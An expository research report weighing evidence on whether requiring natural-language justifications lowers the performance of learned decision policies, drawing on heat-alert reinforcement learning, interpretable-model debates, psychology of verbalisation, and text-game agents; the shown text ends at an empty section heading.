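# Does writing natural-language justifications cost a learned policy performance?

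## What a justification is and where it can enter a decision

A natural-language justification is a text in ordinary words that gives reasons for an action. Some automated decision systems write one for everything they do. For example, a program that recommends treating one patient before another may add that the first patient's vital signs are getting worse. This report covers systems that learn their behaviour from data or by trial and error, so no programmer has written down each decision. Some researchers expect writing justifications to make such a system worse at its task, some expect no difference, and others think a system that has to state its reasons will decide better.

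The demand for justifications comes largely from people who must answer for decisions they did not make alone. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe doctors choosing between two patients, who would be unsure of the reasons for a bare recommendation to treat Patient A. The paper mentions regulators as well as clinicians, and cites surveys in which clinicians preferred systems that allow shared decisions and accountability for errors, even at a modest penalty in performance. It therefore matters in practice whether there is a penalty and how large it is.

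### A policy for heat warnings

Public heat warnings are a convenient running example because Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of the problem for US counties in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*. A season lasts 152 days, from 1 May to 30 September. Each day the system decides whether to issue an alert, and it has a fixed budget of alerts for the season. The information it acts on, called the state, includes how high the day's heat index (a measure combining temperature and humidity) is by that county's standards, whether it is a weekend, how many alerts went out in the past 14 days and how many remain.

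A policy is the learned rule that maps the state to an action, or to a probability for each action. After each action comes a reward, a number that in this case rises as heat-related hospitalizations fall. The simulator computes the expected hospitalization rate for a day as

λ(s) × (1 − a × τ(s)),

where s is the state, λ(s) is the rate with no alert, a is 1 for an alert and 0 for none, and τ(s) is the fraction of hospitalizations that an alert would prevent. The return is the total reward over the season. In many problems researchers discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ a little below 1. Considine and colleagues got their best results with γ = 1, so a hospitalization in September counts as much as one in May.

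Maximizing the total is harder than doing well on any one day. An alert in June may keep people out of hospital that day, but it also uses up part of the budget, and in the fitted model warnings do less good when there have been many of them, an effect called alert fatigue. Reinforcement learning methods look for a policy with a high return by trying actions, observing the rewards and adjusting. Considine and colleagues found that standard algorithms performed poorly on this problem at first. The algorithms beat the alerts that the National Weather Service had actually issued only after the researchers made changes such as confining alerts to very hot days and training a separate policy for each location.

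So far the system has produced no text. To justify an alert, it might write that four alerts remain and the heat index has reached 107 °F, so this is a good day to use one.

### Reasons in words and mechanisms in the network

A justification of this kind is an output of the system. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the explanations it seeks, which must concern the network itself, refer to things really present in it, trace a causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable. The paper distinguishes a language model, which only assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, from the larger software system that uses those probabilities to write. Reading a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text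 it writes before an answer, explains at best the system's behaviour, not the network's internal computation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly contrasts reading a model's outputs and written reasoning with inspecting its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

The text descriptions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) are a borderline case. One language model learns to turn another model's activations into a description, and a third learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The descriptions are in plain English and can include false claims about what the original model had been given to read. But they are measurements that someone else takes of that model, not reasons the model gives, so they fall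 outside the present question.

### How text could change the return

Producing text can change a policy's return only if something connects the text to the actions. Text and actions may share weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in which case training on the text may shift the actions. The system may also condition its action on the text, meaning that the text is among the inputs from which it computes the action. Writing also takes time, during which the situation may change. Finally, text written at one step may become part of the input at a later one.

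Which of these connections exist depends on the system's design, and the usual terms are not enough to identify them. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way of classifying them. In that literature, "post-hoc" usually means that the explanation comes after the policy has finished learning. In this report, a post-hoc explanation is one written after the action has been chosen, even if the policy is still learning. The difference matters because text written during learning can affect the weights.

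#### A separate explainer

The simplest arrangement leaves the policy unchanged and adds a second model that describes its actions afterwards. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, introduced a version of this called "AI rationalization". Twelve people played the arcade game Frogger and said aloud why they made each move. The researchers used 225 pairs of moves and remarks to write a grammar that generated many more such sentences. They then trained a neural network to translate game states and actions into such sentences. On three test maps, it produced the right kind of sentence in 69 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always picking the most common kind.

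The researchers wanted these sentences to match what a person who had made the same move would say, not to expose how the system worked. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) kept that aim in *Automated Rationale Generation* but replaced the synthetic sentences with 60 players' explanations, in their own words, of over 2,000 moves. They also changed the name from "rationalization" to "rationale generation", partly because the earlier term suggests making excuses.

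In the 2017 user study, 53 adults watched three robots do the same task in the same way. One gave reasons, one only announced its moves and one displayed numbers. Viewers were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, although all three had the same return by design. If the explainer has its own weights and the policy neither reads its output nor waits for it to finish, the text cannot affect the policy's return. A forecaster who reads a poor justification and cancels the alert does change what happens to the public, but that outcome depends on the forecaster and the policy together.

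The separation that protects the return also leaves the text only loosely tied to the decision. In one of their 2019 studies, Ehsan and colleagues gave the generator moves made by human players, and it justified those just as readily. They also compared a generator limited to the squares around the frog with one that took in the whole board. A learning agent could play the game well with the limited view, but people chose the whole-board rationales by 48 to 15 when asked which style gave them more confidence in the agent. The preferred text could therefore cite a truck that the agent could not see. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn that trust gained from plausible rationalizations is unfounded unless the rationalizations are grounded in the actual decision process.

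#### One model that acts and then explains

A language model can choose an action and then write the reasons for it. The text cannot affect the action it follows, but writing it can affect other decisions in two ways that are either absent or easy to avoid with a separate explainer.

Suppose that designers train the heat-warning model on both jobs at once, minimizing

L = L_action + β × L_text,

where L_action measures how bad its choices are, L_text measures how bad its justifications are, and β sets how much the justifications count. Every adjustment that improves the justifications also moves the weights that choose the action. This might help: a model that has to mention the remaining budget needs to represent the remaining budget, which the decision depends on too. It might also hurt, if the weights come to serve good phrasing at the expense of good timing. The formula leaves both possibilities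 open.

The other route is feedback: a justification that stays in the model's input can influence later choices, for better or worse. Designers can close both routes. Tec and colleagues have a language model explain each action after choosing it, but training does not change that model's weights, and the algorithm builds the next prompt from the new state and the remaining budget.

#### Explain-then-act

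In the explain-then-act arrangement, the text comes first and the action depends on it. In the simplest system in the same paper, the language model reads a description of the task and the day, then writes some thoughts about the situation. From these it derives a rule, such as to issue a warning above 105 °F if at least three warnings remain. It chooses the action based on the thoughts and the rule, and only then writes an explanation for human readers. Deleting the rule might well change that day's action, but deleting the explanation would not.

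If e stands for the text written beforehand, the probability of an action is

π(a | s) = Σ_e q(e | s) × π(a | s, e),

where q(e | s) is the chance of writing text e in state s, and the sum runs over all the texts the model might write. On the same day the model may write one text that favours an alert and, on another run, one that counsels saving it. The return can rise if the text brings out something that a direct choice would miss, and fall if it leads the model astray. It is also possible for the action to have the same probabilities whatever the text says, in which case the conditioning route is idle even though the words came first.

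In explain-then-act, justifications can also affect actions by the other routes. Training on justifications may change weights that the policy uses to choose actions, and earlier text may stay in the input. The policy also has to finish writing before it acts, a delay that hardly matters for one heat warning a day but could matter a good deal for a vehicle in traffic.

In the full system of Tec and colleagues, the language model proposes several rules, typically five, and a separate network learns by reinforcement which one to follow. The network's reward is the ordinary task reward plus a bonus when a language model acting as judge rates the rule as informative and consistent with the action. This bonus could lead the network to choose rules that serve the task less well. When the researchers removed it in the heat-warning environment, the task reward stayed steady or rose slightly, while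 the scores for explanation quality dropped considerably. Any loss of task reward from the bonus was therefore small there, though the paper describes the environment as noisy.

#### Training-only explanation

Designers can also use justifications only during training. The model learns to predict both the action and the reasons, perhaps from examples that put the action first, and in use it stops once it has given the action. The justifications can then affect the return only through the shared weights, because there is no text to condition on, wait for or feed back. A gain from this arrangement would suggest that learning to explain had improved what the model learned about the task. However, nobody gets to read a justification unless the designers let the model carry on writing after it has acted.

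### Explanation cost

The explanation cost is the return of a policy without justifications minus the return of a matched policy with them:

C = J(without) − J(with),

where J is the expected return. A positive C is a loss and a negative C is a gain. Only reward from the task itself should count, since any bonus for well-written text would flatter the policy that writes. "Matched" means that the two policies start from the same model, learn from the same kind of experience and face the same environment, so that the justifications are the only deliberate difference between them.

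The policies being compared should also have had the same amount of training, which can be measured in steps, computation or time. Suppose two heat-warning policies are compared, with return measured as hospitalizations avoided per season. One is an answer-only policy, a language model that outputs the action with no reasons, and the other explains and then acts. Each training step of the explaining policy takes four times as much computation as a step of the answer-only policy, because it has to write justifications, but only two and a half times as long, because the hardware can write many of them in parallel. After 10,000 steps, the explaining policy has a return of 44.

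| What the comparison holds equal | Steps for the answer-only policy | Its return | Return with justifications | Explanation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 10,000 | 40 | 44 | −4 |
| Wall-clock time | 25,000 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Compute | 40,000 | 47 | 44 | 3 |

Comparing the same two policies gives a gain, no difference and a loss, and all three figures are correct. Comparing them at equal steps is natural when experience is scarce, as it would be if the system had to learn from real summers. When a simulator can supply extra steps with little beyond added computation, comparing at equal compute seems fairer. Training both policies until neither improves might give yet another result.

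Tec and colleagues compared their rule-writing system with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that worked from numerical data and wrote no text. With 2,000 steps each, the rule-writing system earned more reward in all three environments. With 100,000 steps, PPO overtook it in the two environments that involved assigning monitoring devices to patients but remained behind on heat warnings. Neither result is an explanation cost as defined here, because the rule-writing system contained a large language model and PPO did not, so the gap also reflects whatever that model had already learned about heat and patients. The paper's other baselines all write some kind of text. A matched test would keep the language model and remove only the rules and the reasoning.

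## The view that explaining costs performance

Many researchers expect a learned policy to perform worse if it writes justifications. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, which describes a US military research programme, Gunning and Aha (2019) write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between how well a machine-learning method performs and how explainable it is. The case for this view draws on two short mathematical arguments, experience with prediction methods, and experiments in which people's judgments got worse after they put things into words.

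### A smaller set of policies

Let Π be the set of all policies a system could follow, and let Π_E contain only those for which it can give an acceptable justification. Every policy in Π_E is also in Π, so

max over Π_E of J(π) ≤ max over Π of J(π),

where J is the expected return, as before. The two sides are equal if at least one of the best policies in Π also belongs to Π_E. If none of them does, the inequality is strict and the requirement to justify has a price.

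Suppose a health department accepts only heat warnings that it can defend in one sentence, naming a heat-index threshold and a minimum number of remaining alerts. If the best policy also depends on the day of the week and on how many alerts went out in the past fortnight, in a way that no such sentence can express, the department loses some return. It loses nothing if the best policy is a simple threshold rule, but the requirement cannot raise the best achievable return in either case.

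The argument works only if requiring a justification rules out some policies in Π. This is easy to accept for models that people are meant to read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls the necessary trade-off a myth, but still describes an interpretable model as usually "constrained in model form", for example by using few variables. It is less obvious for written justifications. A separate explainer leaves Π unchanged. A large enough explain-then-act model that may write anything can write a stock sentence, ignore it and act exactly as an answer-only policy would. Π shrinks only when the text must meet further requirements, such as giving the real reasons, being clear enough for a reader to follow, or being finished before a deadline. The argument is therefore strongest for the more demanding kinds of justification,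 which are also the more useful ones.

A common reply is that the inequality compares the best policies in each set, while finite training may find neither. Let M and M_E be the highest returns available in Π and Π_E, and let g and g_E be the amounts by which the trained policies fall short of them. The explanation cost is then

C = (M − M_E) − (g − g_E).

C can be negative even though the first bracket cannot. In the earlier example, the heat-warning policies had returns of 40 without justifications and 44 with them after equal numbers of training steps. Suppose their ceilings are 50 and 48, respectively. Then C = 2 − (10 − 4) = −4, which is a gain even though the justifying policy has the lower ceiling. Similarly, Considine and colleagues confined alerts to very hot days, which could not have improved the best possible policy but was among the changes that helped their algorithms find a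 good one.

Someone who expects explaining to reduce performance can answer that this advantage is temporary, because g and g_E shrink towards zero and C approaches 2 as both policies approach their ceilings. g_E also isn't guaranteed to be the smaller shortfall, since training on text may add noise. The dispute is therefore partly about how far real policies are from their ceilings when training stops. The rule-writing system of Tec and colleagues led early but later lost its lead on two of three tasks, as we would expect if the advantage is temporary, although that was not a matched comparison. In their view, greater trust and adaptability can justify the shortfall.

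### A reward for explaining

A cost can also arise when no policy is forbidden. Suppose designers score each justification and train the system to maximize

r + λE,

where r is the task reward, E is the explanation score and λ ≥ 0 sets how much the score counts. Action A earns 10 and its justification scores 0.2. Action B earns 9 and its justification scores 0.9. Perhaps A rests on many weak signals that are hard to put into a sentence, while B rests on one obvious fact.

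The totals are 10 + 0.2λ for A and 9 + 0.9λ for B, so B has the higher total when λ > 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. With λ = 1 the totals are 10.2 and 9.9, and the system still takes A. With λ = 2 they are 10.4 and 10.8, so the system takes B and gives up one unit of task reward for a better explanation.

The same holds for whole policies. Let policy 1 be optimal at λ₁ and policy 2 at a larger λ₂, and write J and E for their task returns and total explanation scores. Because each is optimal at its own weight,

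J₁ + λ₁E₁ ≥ J₂ + λ₁E₂ and J₂ + λ₂E₂ ≥ J₁ + λ₂E₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(E₂ − E₁) ≥ 0, so E₂ is at least as large as E₁. The left-hand inequality then implies that J₁ is at least as large as J₂. Putting more weight on explanation therefore cannot raise the optimal policy's task return. The return may stay the same, either because λ is still too small to change any of the policy's choices or because the best actions are also the easiest to explain. This result holds for optimal policies, but not necessarily for trained ones.

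Tec and colleagues used an objective of this kind with λ = 1. Their explanation score is the average of a language model's answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether someone could infer the best action from the rule alone, whether the rule has enough detail about when it applies, and whether it is compatible with the action taken. The answer to the last question was always yes, so only the other two could lead the system away from its task. The task reward barely changed when the researchers removed the score. λ = 1 could be a weak or a strong weight, because its effect depends on the units of the task reward. Counting hospitalizations in thousands instead of single cases would make the explanation score count a thousand times more relative to the task reward at the same λ.

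### Breiman's trees and forests

Much of the belief in a trade-off predates systems that write. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He helped develop CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees, and later random forests.

A decision tree is a series of questions leading to a prediction, which a reader can follow from top to bottom. Breiman showed judges in Colorado a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One branch separated out District N, where cases took longer, and Breiman later heard one judge tell another that he had always known that district was dragging its feet. A random forest builds perhaps 50 or 100 trees, each with some randomness, and combines their predictions by vote. It usually predicts better than a single tree, but nobody can easily trace how it reached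 a prediction. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

There were data behind the grades for prediction. Breiman compared single CART trees with forests on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on all of them. These are five of the results:

| Data set | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
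|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

This is good evidence that forests beat the trees CART produced, but weaker evidence about decision trees in general. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that CART builds a tree by rules of thumb and does not search for the best one overall, so it may miss a tree that is both accurate and readable. Newer algorithms can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, which computers in 1984 could not have done. In the notation above, Breiman may have mistaken a large g_E, the failure to find the best simple model, for a large difference between M and M_E.

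Rudin also argues that simple models should do well on noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Many different models are then about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin grants that this may not hold to the same extent where the input settles the answer, as when a program recognizes a chair in a photograph, and that complex neural networks dominate there. Breiman's figures roughly fit this division, since the forest's advantage was very large on letters and digits and almost nothing on diabetes. A heat-warning policy faces a noisy problem because nobody can tell from the weather alone who will end up in hospital. On Rudin's account, a simple rule might therefore lose little performance.

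Breiman recommends going for accuracy first and then trying to find out why the model works, and he adds that from a goal-oriented viewpoint there is no dilemma. This is close to post-hoc explanation. A program could describe each of a random forest's predictions in a sentence without changing any of them. Breiman's error rates are relevant to written justifications only if the policy has to be simple enough for a short text to describe it accurately.

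### The DARPA chart

The best-known chart of the trade-off comes from DARPA, which ran the programme Gunning and Aha described. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed an early version to researchers considering applying for funding. The chart plots methods by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning is the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees are the least accurate and most explainable.

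The graph was not based on data. Gunning's slide labels the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha use the same word for the graph in their article. Rudin complained in 2018 that the axes had no units and that it was unclear which algorithms would produce such a figure. Rudin added that it would be unfair to compare a 1984 tree-growing method with a 2018 neural network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. In Rudin's work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Being able to understand the results, and so find and correct mistakes in the data, made a bigger difference.

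The chart is better read as the programme founders' view of the methods of the day. Gunning labelled the list of methods "today" and set the programme the task of producing more explainable models that still performed well, which would make little sense if the trade-off were a law. Gunning and Aha also describe planned experiments in which people would do a task with all of a system's explanations, some of them, or none. A control condition would use a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first three conditions would show how the explanations affect the user. Only the control condition could reveal a loss in the system's own performance, though the control system might also differ in other ways.

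### When people put things into words

Some evidence that putting things into words can hurt performance comes from psychology. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated task such as listing US states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were less likely to identify him in a line-up, by 25 percentage points in one study and 22 in another.

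Dozens of laboratories later repeated the experiment with a shared, pre-registered protocol (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014, *Registered replication report*). Participants watched a 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and did a crossword for 20 minutes. They then saw eight faces, one of them the robber's. The protocol had mistakenly reversed the order of two tasks, so many of the laboratories ran a second version that matched the study with the 25-point loss.

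| Order of tasks after the video | Laboratories | Change in correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, crossword, line-up | 31 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| Crossword, description, line-up | 22 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

The effect is real, then, but it was about four times as large when people wrote their descriptions just before choosing from the line-up. It is unclear from this design whether that was because the line-up followed immediately or because people had waited before describing the face, since reversing the order of the tasks changed both delays.

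Describing the robber may also not have damaged anyone's memory. Among participants who failed to identify him, those who had written a description were less likely to pick an innocent face and more likely to say that he was not there. Writing may have made them more cautious. Because the robber was in every line-up, caution could only lower their scores. A fairer test would include some line-ups without him.

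*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) tested the effect of giving reasons, which is closer to the present question than describing a face. It asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams, and some first analysed why they felt as they did about each one. The jams were spread widely across a ranking of 45 brands by seven trained tasters, according to a version of the procedure published by the video journal JoVE. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than students who did not. The ratings of those who just tasted the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts', according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*. A second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, also used expert opinion as the standard.

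These results are less secure than the line-up findings. The jam study had 49 students, so each group was small, and there appears to be no replication on the scale of the robbery experiments. Agreement with experts is also open to question as a standard, because a student who disagrees with an expert about jam has not obviously made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons need not be harmful, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. They worry that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone, but when asked for reasons may rely on whichever ones come to mind, and these can support a different preference.

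An explain-then-act policy could go wrong like this if its text focused on what is easy to say, such as today's heat index, and left out a pattern that is hard to put into words. Some language models do choose worse after reasoning. But unlike a witness, who cannot watch the robbery again, a language model normally still has the original input when it acts, and writing gives it more computation than answering immediately would. *When do words hurt?* finds that even in people, the demands of the final memory task can weaken or reverse the effect.

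## The view that explanation and performance can coexist

Requiring justifications may rule out the best policy but reduce performance very little, if some policy with acceptable justifications performs almost as well. Rudin, whose 2018 paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, thinks something similar is common in prediction. Rudin argues that nobody should assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, without claiming that one never occurs. The argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and numbers of previous arrests. When such data are well prepared, deep neural networks and random forests often predict no better than short lists of rules.

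One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and found three rules that predict about as well. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Such a prediction is easy to turn into a true sentence, such as "The program predicted an arrest because he is a 19-year-old man."

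Matching COMPAS is poor evidence about the best that opaque machine learning can do, because COMPAS, though secret, may not be complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin believes it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The FICO Explainable ML Challenge, a 2018 credit-scoring contest, is a better test. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well on the contest data, and one of them won a prize.

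### Many nearly equal models

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, which contains every model that predicts about as well as the best one. With limited data, many models are often almost equally accurate but disagree about individual cases. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains functions that a simpler function can approximate well, in which case the simpler function may also belong to the set.

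The idea carries over to policies. For a tolerance ε ≥ 0, let

R(ε) = {π in Π : J(π) ≥ M − ε},

where Π is again the set of all policies, J is the expected return and M is the highest return available in Π. If even one member of R(ε) also belongs to Π_E, the policies with acceptable justifications, then M − M_E ≤ ε. In the heat-warning example with ceilings of 50 and 48, R(2) contains a policy that the health department could justify and R(1) does not.

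The weak step in the argument is inferring that a large set of policies that perform about equally well contains a simple one. Rudin hedges this step with "often" and "probably", and such a set could contain millions of near-copies of one complicated policy and nothing simple. The argument also relies on data being finite, which matters less when designers can train a policy in a simulator for as long as they like, because more experience eventually separates policies that only seemed equal. But some policies do have nearly equal returns, because many decisions hardly matter. For example, moving one heat alert from a Tuesday to an equally hot Wednesday changes the policy but barely changes the season's hospitalizations.

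Researchers disagree about how many problems have good simple solutions. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, many interesting real-world problems have no adequate model that people can read directly. The paper also cites an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin reports working on many high-stakes problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding one that needed a black box. That experience is useful, but a specialist in interpretable models may tend to work on problems that suit those models.

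"Interpretable model" also has no rigorous definition, an objection *No silver bullet* raises against this whole line of work. Without one, it is hard to say whether a Rashomon set contains a model that people would understand or merely a short one. The paper holds that even supposedly interpretable models must be explained.

### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

Rudin wants the model itself to be readable, and offers little support for keeping a complicated policy and attaching a separate explainer to it. If the explainer agrees with the model it explains 90 per cent of the time, its explanations are wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user cannot tell which ones to trust.

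Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may not describe how the model produced them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to account for them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never used race.

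Rudin also argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, making the original unnecessary. This is right about explanations of a whole model, but a justification usually concerns a single decision. Rudin points out that even a large logical model can have a small explanation for each case. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves reaches any of them in ten yes-or-no questions. So a policy can be far too big to read while each of its decisions still has a short, true explanation. Π_E may therefore be much larger than the set of tiny policies.

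### Policies as short programs

Rudin's examples concern prediction, where a mistake about one person doesn't affect the next case. A policy's mistakes affect the states it reaches later, so even if interpretable models predict nearly as well as black boxes, interpretable policies may not achieve nearly the same return. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) tested simple policies directly on 16 control problems and video games.

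The researchers trained decision trees, weighted sums and tiny neural networks to imitate much larger neural networks that already played well. In the more successful methods, the small policy acted, the researchers recorded what the large network would have done in each state the small policy reached, and they then retrained the small policy on everything recorded so far. Training only on the large network's own games worked less well, probably because a small policy makes mistakes that lead to states the large network never visits.

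This produced about 40,000 small policies. Kohler and colleagues rewrote them as plain Python programs using arithmetic and if-statements, then measured each program's size and how long it took to compute an action. They used size to approximate the effort of reading the whole policy, and time to approximate the effort of working out one action by hand. Both measures broadly agree with earlier studies of human readers, but the experiment didn't test these programs on people.

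In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward. In Pong, a policy had to be at least moderately simple to solve the game. The researchers suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalize. None of the programs solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state contains 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. The best compromise between reward and simplicity was a small neural network in LunarLander and a decision tree in Pong, so the researchers conclude that no single type of policy is best everywhere.

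The Pong result compares the small policies with one another, and the score that counted as solving an Atari game was never higher than the large network's own, so the result doesn't mean that a simple program beat the original network. By the same reasoning, the programs lost some performance on Seaquest. It is harder to say how much of that loss is unavoidable. The trees came from CART, the step-by-step method that Rudin blames for the poor performance of Breiman's trees, so a better search might find a program that works. But the researchers used a version of the Atari games that lists object positions instead of supplying raw pixels. This gave the small policies the kind of meaningful features that Rudin's argument relies on, which a policy working from camera images would not have.

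Readable policies can also help the people who train them. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse et al., 2024) reports competitive results for policies that base their decisions on concepts a person can inspect. By inspecting them, the researchers discovered that a Pong policy had not learned what its designers intended, a previously unknown problem that they were able to fix. Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid benefited in the same way. Comparing two finished policies would miss this benefit, because the improvement comes from a person who reads one policy and then trains a better one.

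### Running the explanation as the policy

A small program is readable, but it isn't a justification in ordinary words. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with written explanations, turned them into rules, and let the rules act in place of the original policy.

Their method starts with a record of at least 10,000 steps from a trained neural network. It sorts each measurement into levels, such as low, medium and high, and looks for combinations of levels that often occur with a particular action. A template is then used to turn these combinations into sentences, such as one saying that the network tilts an antenna upwards when interference is below medium and throughput is low. To test the sentences, the researchers converted them back into rules. In each new state, the rules favour the action that the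 network chose most often under the matching conditions. If no condition matches, the rules use the nearest one.

The antenna task comes from a telecommunications simulator with seven base stations and 10,000 users. At each step an antenna tilts one degree up, one degree down or not at all, and the reward combines signal coverage and signal quality, with a maximum of 1. The neural network averaged 0.554 per step, and the best set of rules averaged 0.544, about 2 per cent less. The rules did slightly better on coverage, so the loss was in signal quality.

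These rules chose the same action as the network in only 70 per cent of the recorded states. Another set matched it in 80 per cent but scored lower, at 0.505. If the difference is more than noise, it fits the Rashomon argument well, since a policy could then disagree with a good one nearly a third of the time and be almost as good. But the simulations took a lot of computation, and Terra and colleagues tested only a few sets of rules on this task.

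The rules did much worse on CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They matched the network's action about 73 per cent of the time, averaged over the settings tried, but earned only about 17 per cent of the highest total recorded in that task. An antenna at a bad angle can move back at the next step, whereas a CartPole episode ends when the pole falls. The rules also did badly in LunarLander, but they sometimes completed MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. Terra and colleagues conclude that harder tasks still need a more complex policy. Their results also suggest that the rules' performance depends on how much harm a few wrong actions do, since the rules did so much better on antennas than on CartPole at about the same rate of agreement.

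### HEX-RL: sentences from inside a network

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes HEX-RL, a system that plays text adventures such as Zork, in which the player reads descriptions of places and types commands. Its policy is a neural network designed so that its own calculations would supply the explanations.

At each turn, a language model trained to answer questions about these games reads the latest text and answers queries such as what the player is carrying. The answers become facts of the form (player, has, lamp). HEX-RL adds these facts to a knowledge graph, a record of things and the relations between them. It then sorts the graph into four smaller ones, which cover the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other information such as location.

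The network then converts the graphs into lists of numbers. Let q represent the game's text together with the full graph, and let g_i represent the i-th small graph. The system computes

v = q + Σ_i α_i ⊙ g_i,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The α_i are attention weights, which the network computes from q and the small graphs and which set how strongly each part contributes to v. The policy uses v to choose a command. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward, and the attention weights change along with everything else.

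To explain a command, HEX-RL puts the facts with the largest weights into templates, so that (player, has, lamp) becomes "I have lamp". In one turn from Zork, the player is up a tree next to a nest containing a jewelled egg. The command is "take egg" and the explanation is "egg is interactable". That fact had a large weight in the calculation, but it doesn't explain why the player would want the egg. A large weight also doesn't prove that the command would have been different without that fact.

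HEX-RL can also give longer explanations. After training, it searches hundreds of recorded games for steps that later steps depended on, such as taking the egg before opening it. This analysis cannot affect the score because the games are already over.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on nine games, with five training runs, and compared it with several others. The strongest was Q*BERT, which also builds a knowledge graph by answering questions. These are the average scores from the last 100 episodes, for the four games with the largest differences in points and for all nine together:

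| Game | Highest possible score | Q*BERT | HEX-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 30 | 18 | 13.8 |
| Pentari | 70 | 50 | 44.7 |
| Zork | 350 | 35 | 30.2 |
| Detective | 360 | 274 | 276.9 |
| Mean completion, nine games | 100% | 30.8% | 28.2% |

HEX-RL had a higher mean maximum score, at 35.8 per cent against 34.9 per cent. Peng and colleagues report that, on average, it was significantly better than Q*BERT in one game, worse in two and comparable in six. They conclude that careful design can produce explainable agents that "do not lose performance" compared with the best systems of the time.

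The averages matter more than the maxima, because a single lucky episode can set a maximum. On average, HEX-RL was 2.6 percentage points behind. About 1.6 of those points come from Library, a short game where a few marks make a large percentage difference because only 30 are available. Five runs are too few to tell whether the loss is real. The 28.2 per cent figure also comes from a version that received an extra reward for discovering new facts. HEX-RL completed 27.2 per cent when trained on the game score alone.

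The experiment tests whether building a network to supply explanations makes it play worse, so the difference between Q*BERT and HEX-RL, whatever its true size, does not measure the effect of writing the explanations. Q*BERT lacks the four small graphs and the attention over them, so it is a different architecture rather than HEX-RL without explanations. By design, switching off HEX-RL's explanations would leave every command the same, because the templates only describe weights that the network has already computed. SHA-KG, another system in the comparison, is closer to HEX-RL in architecture because it also uses attention over small graphs, although it builds them by fixed rules. It completed 27.2 per cent of the games on average, the same as HEX-RL trained on the score alone.

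HEX-RL did improve the explanations. Peng and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of explanations, one from HEX-RL and one that used a simpler network's attention to pick out words from the game's text. People preferred HEX-RL's for confidence, understanding and, by a smaller margin, sounding human. Some of those who chose the other kind found HEX-RL's sentences robotic.

### Choosing among written rules

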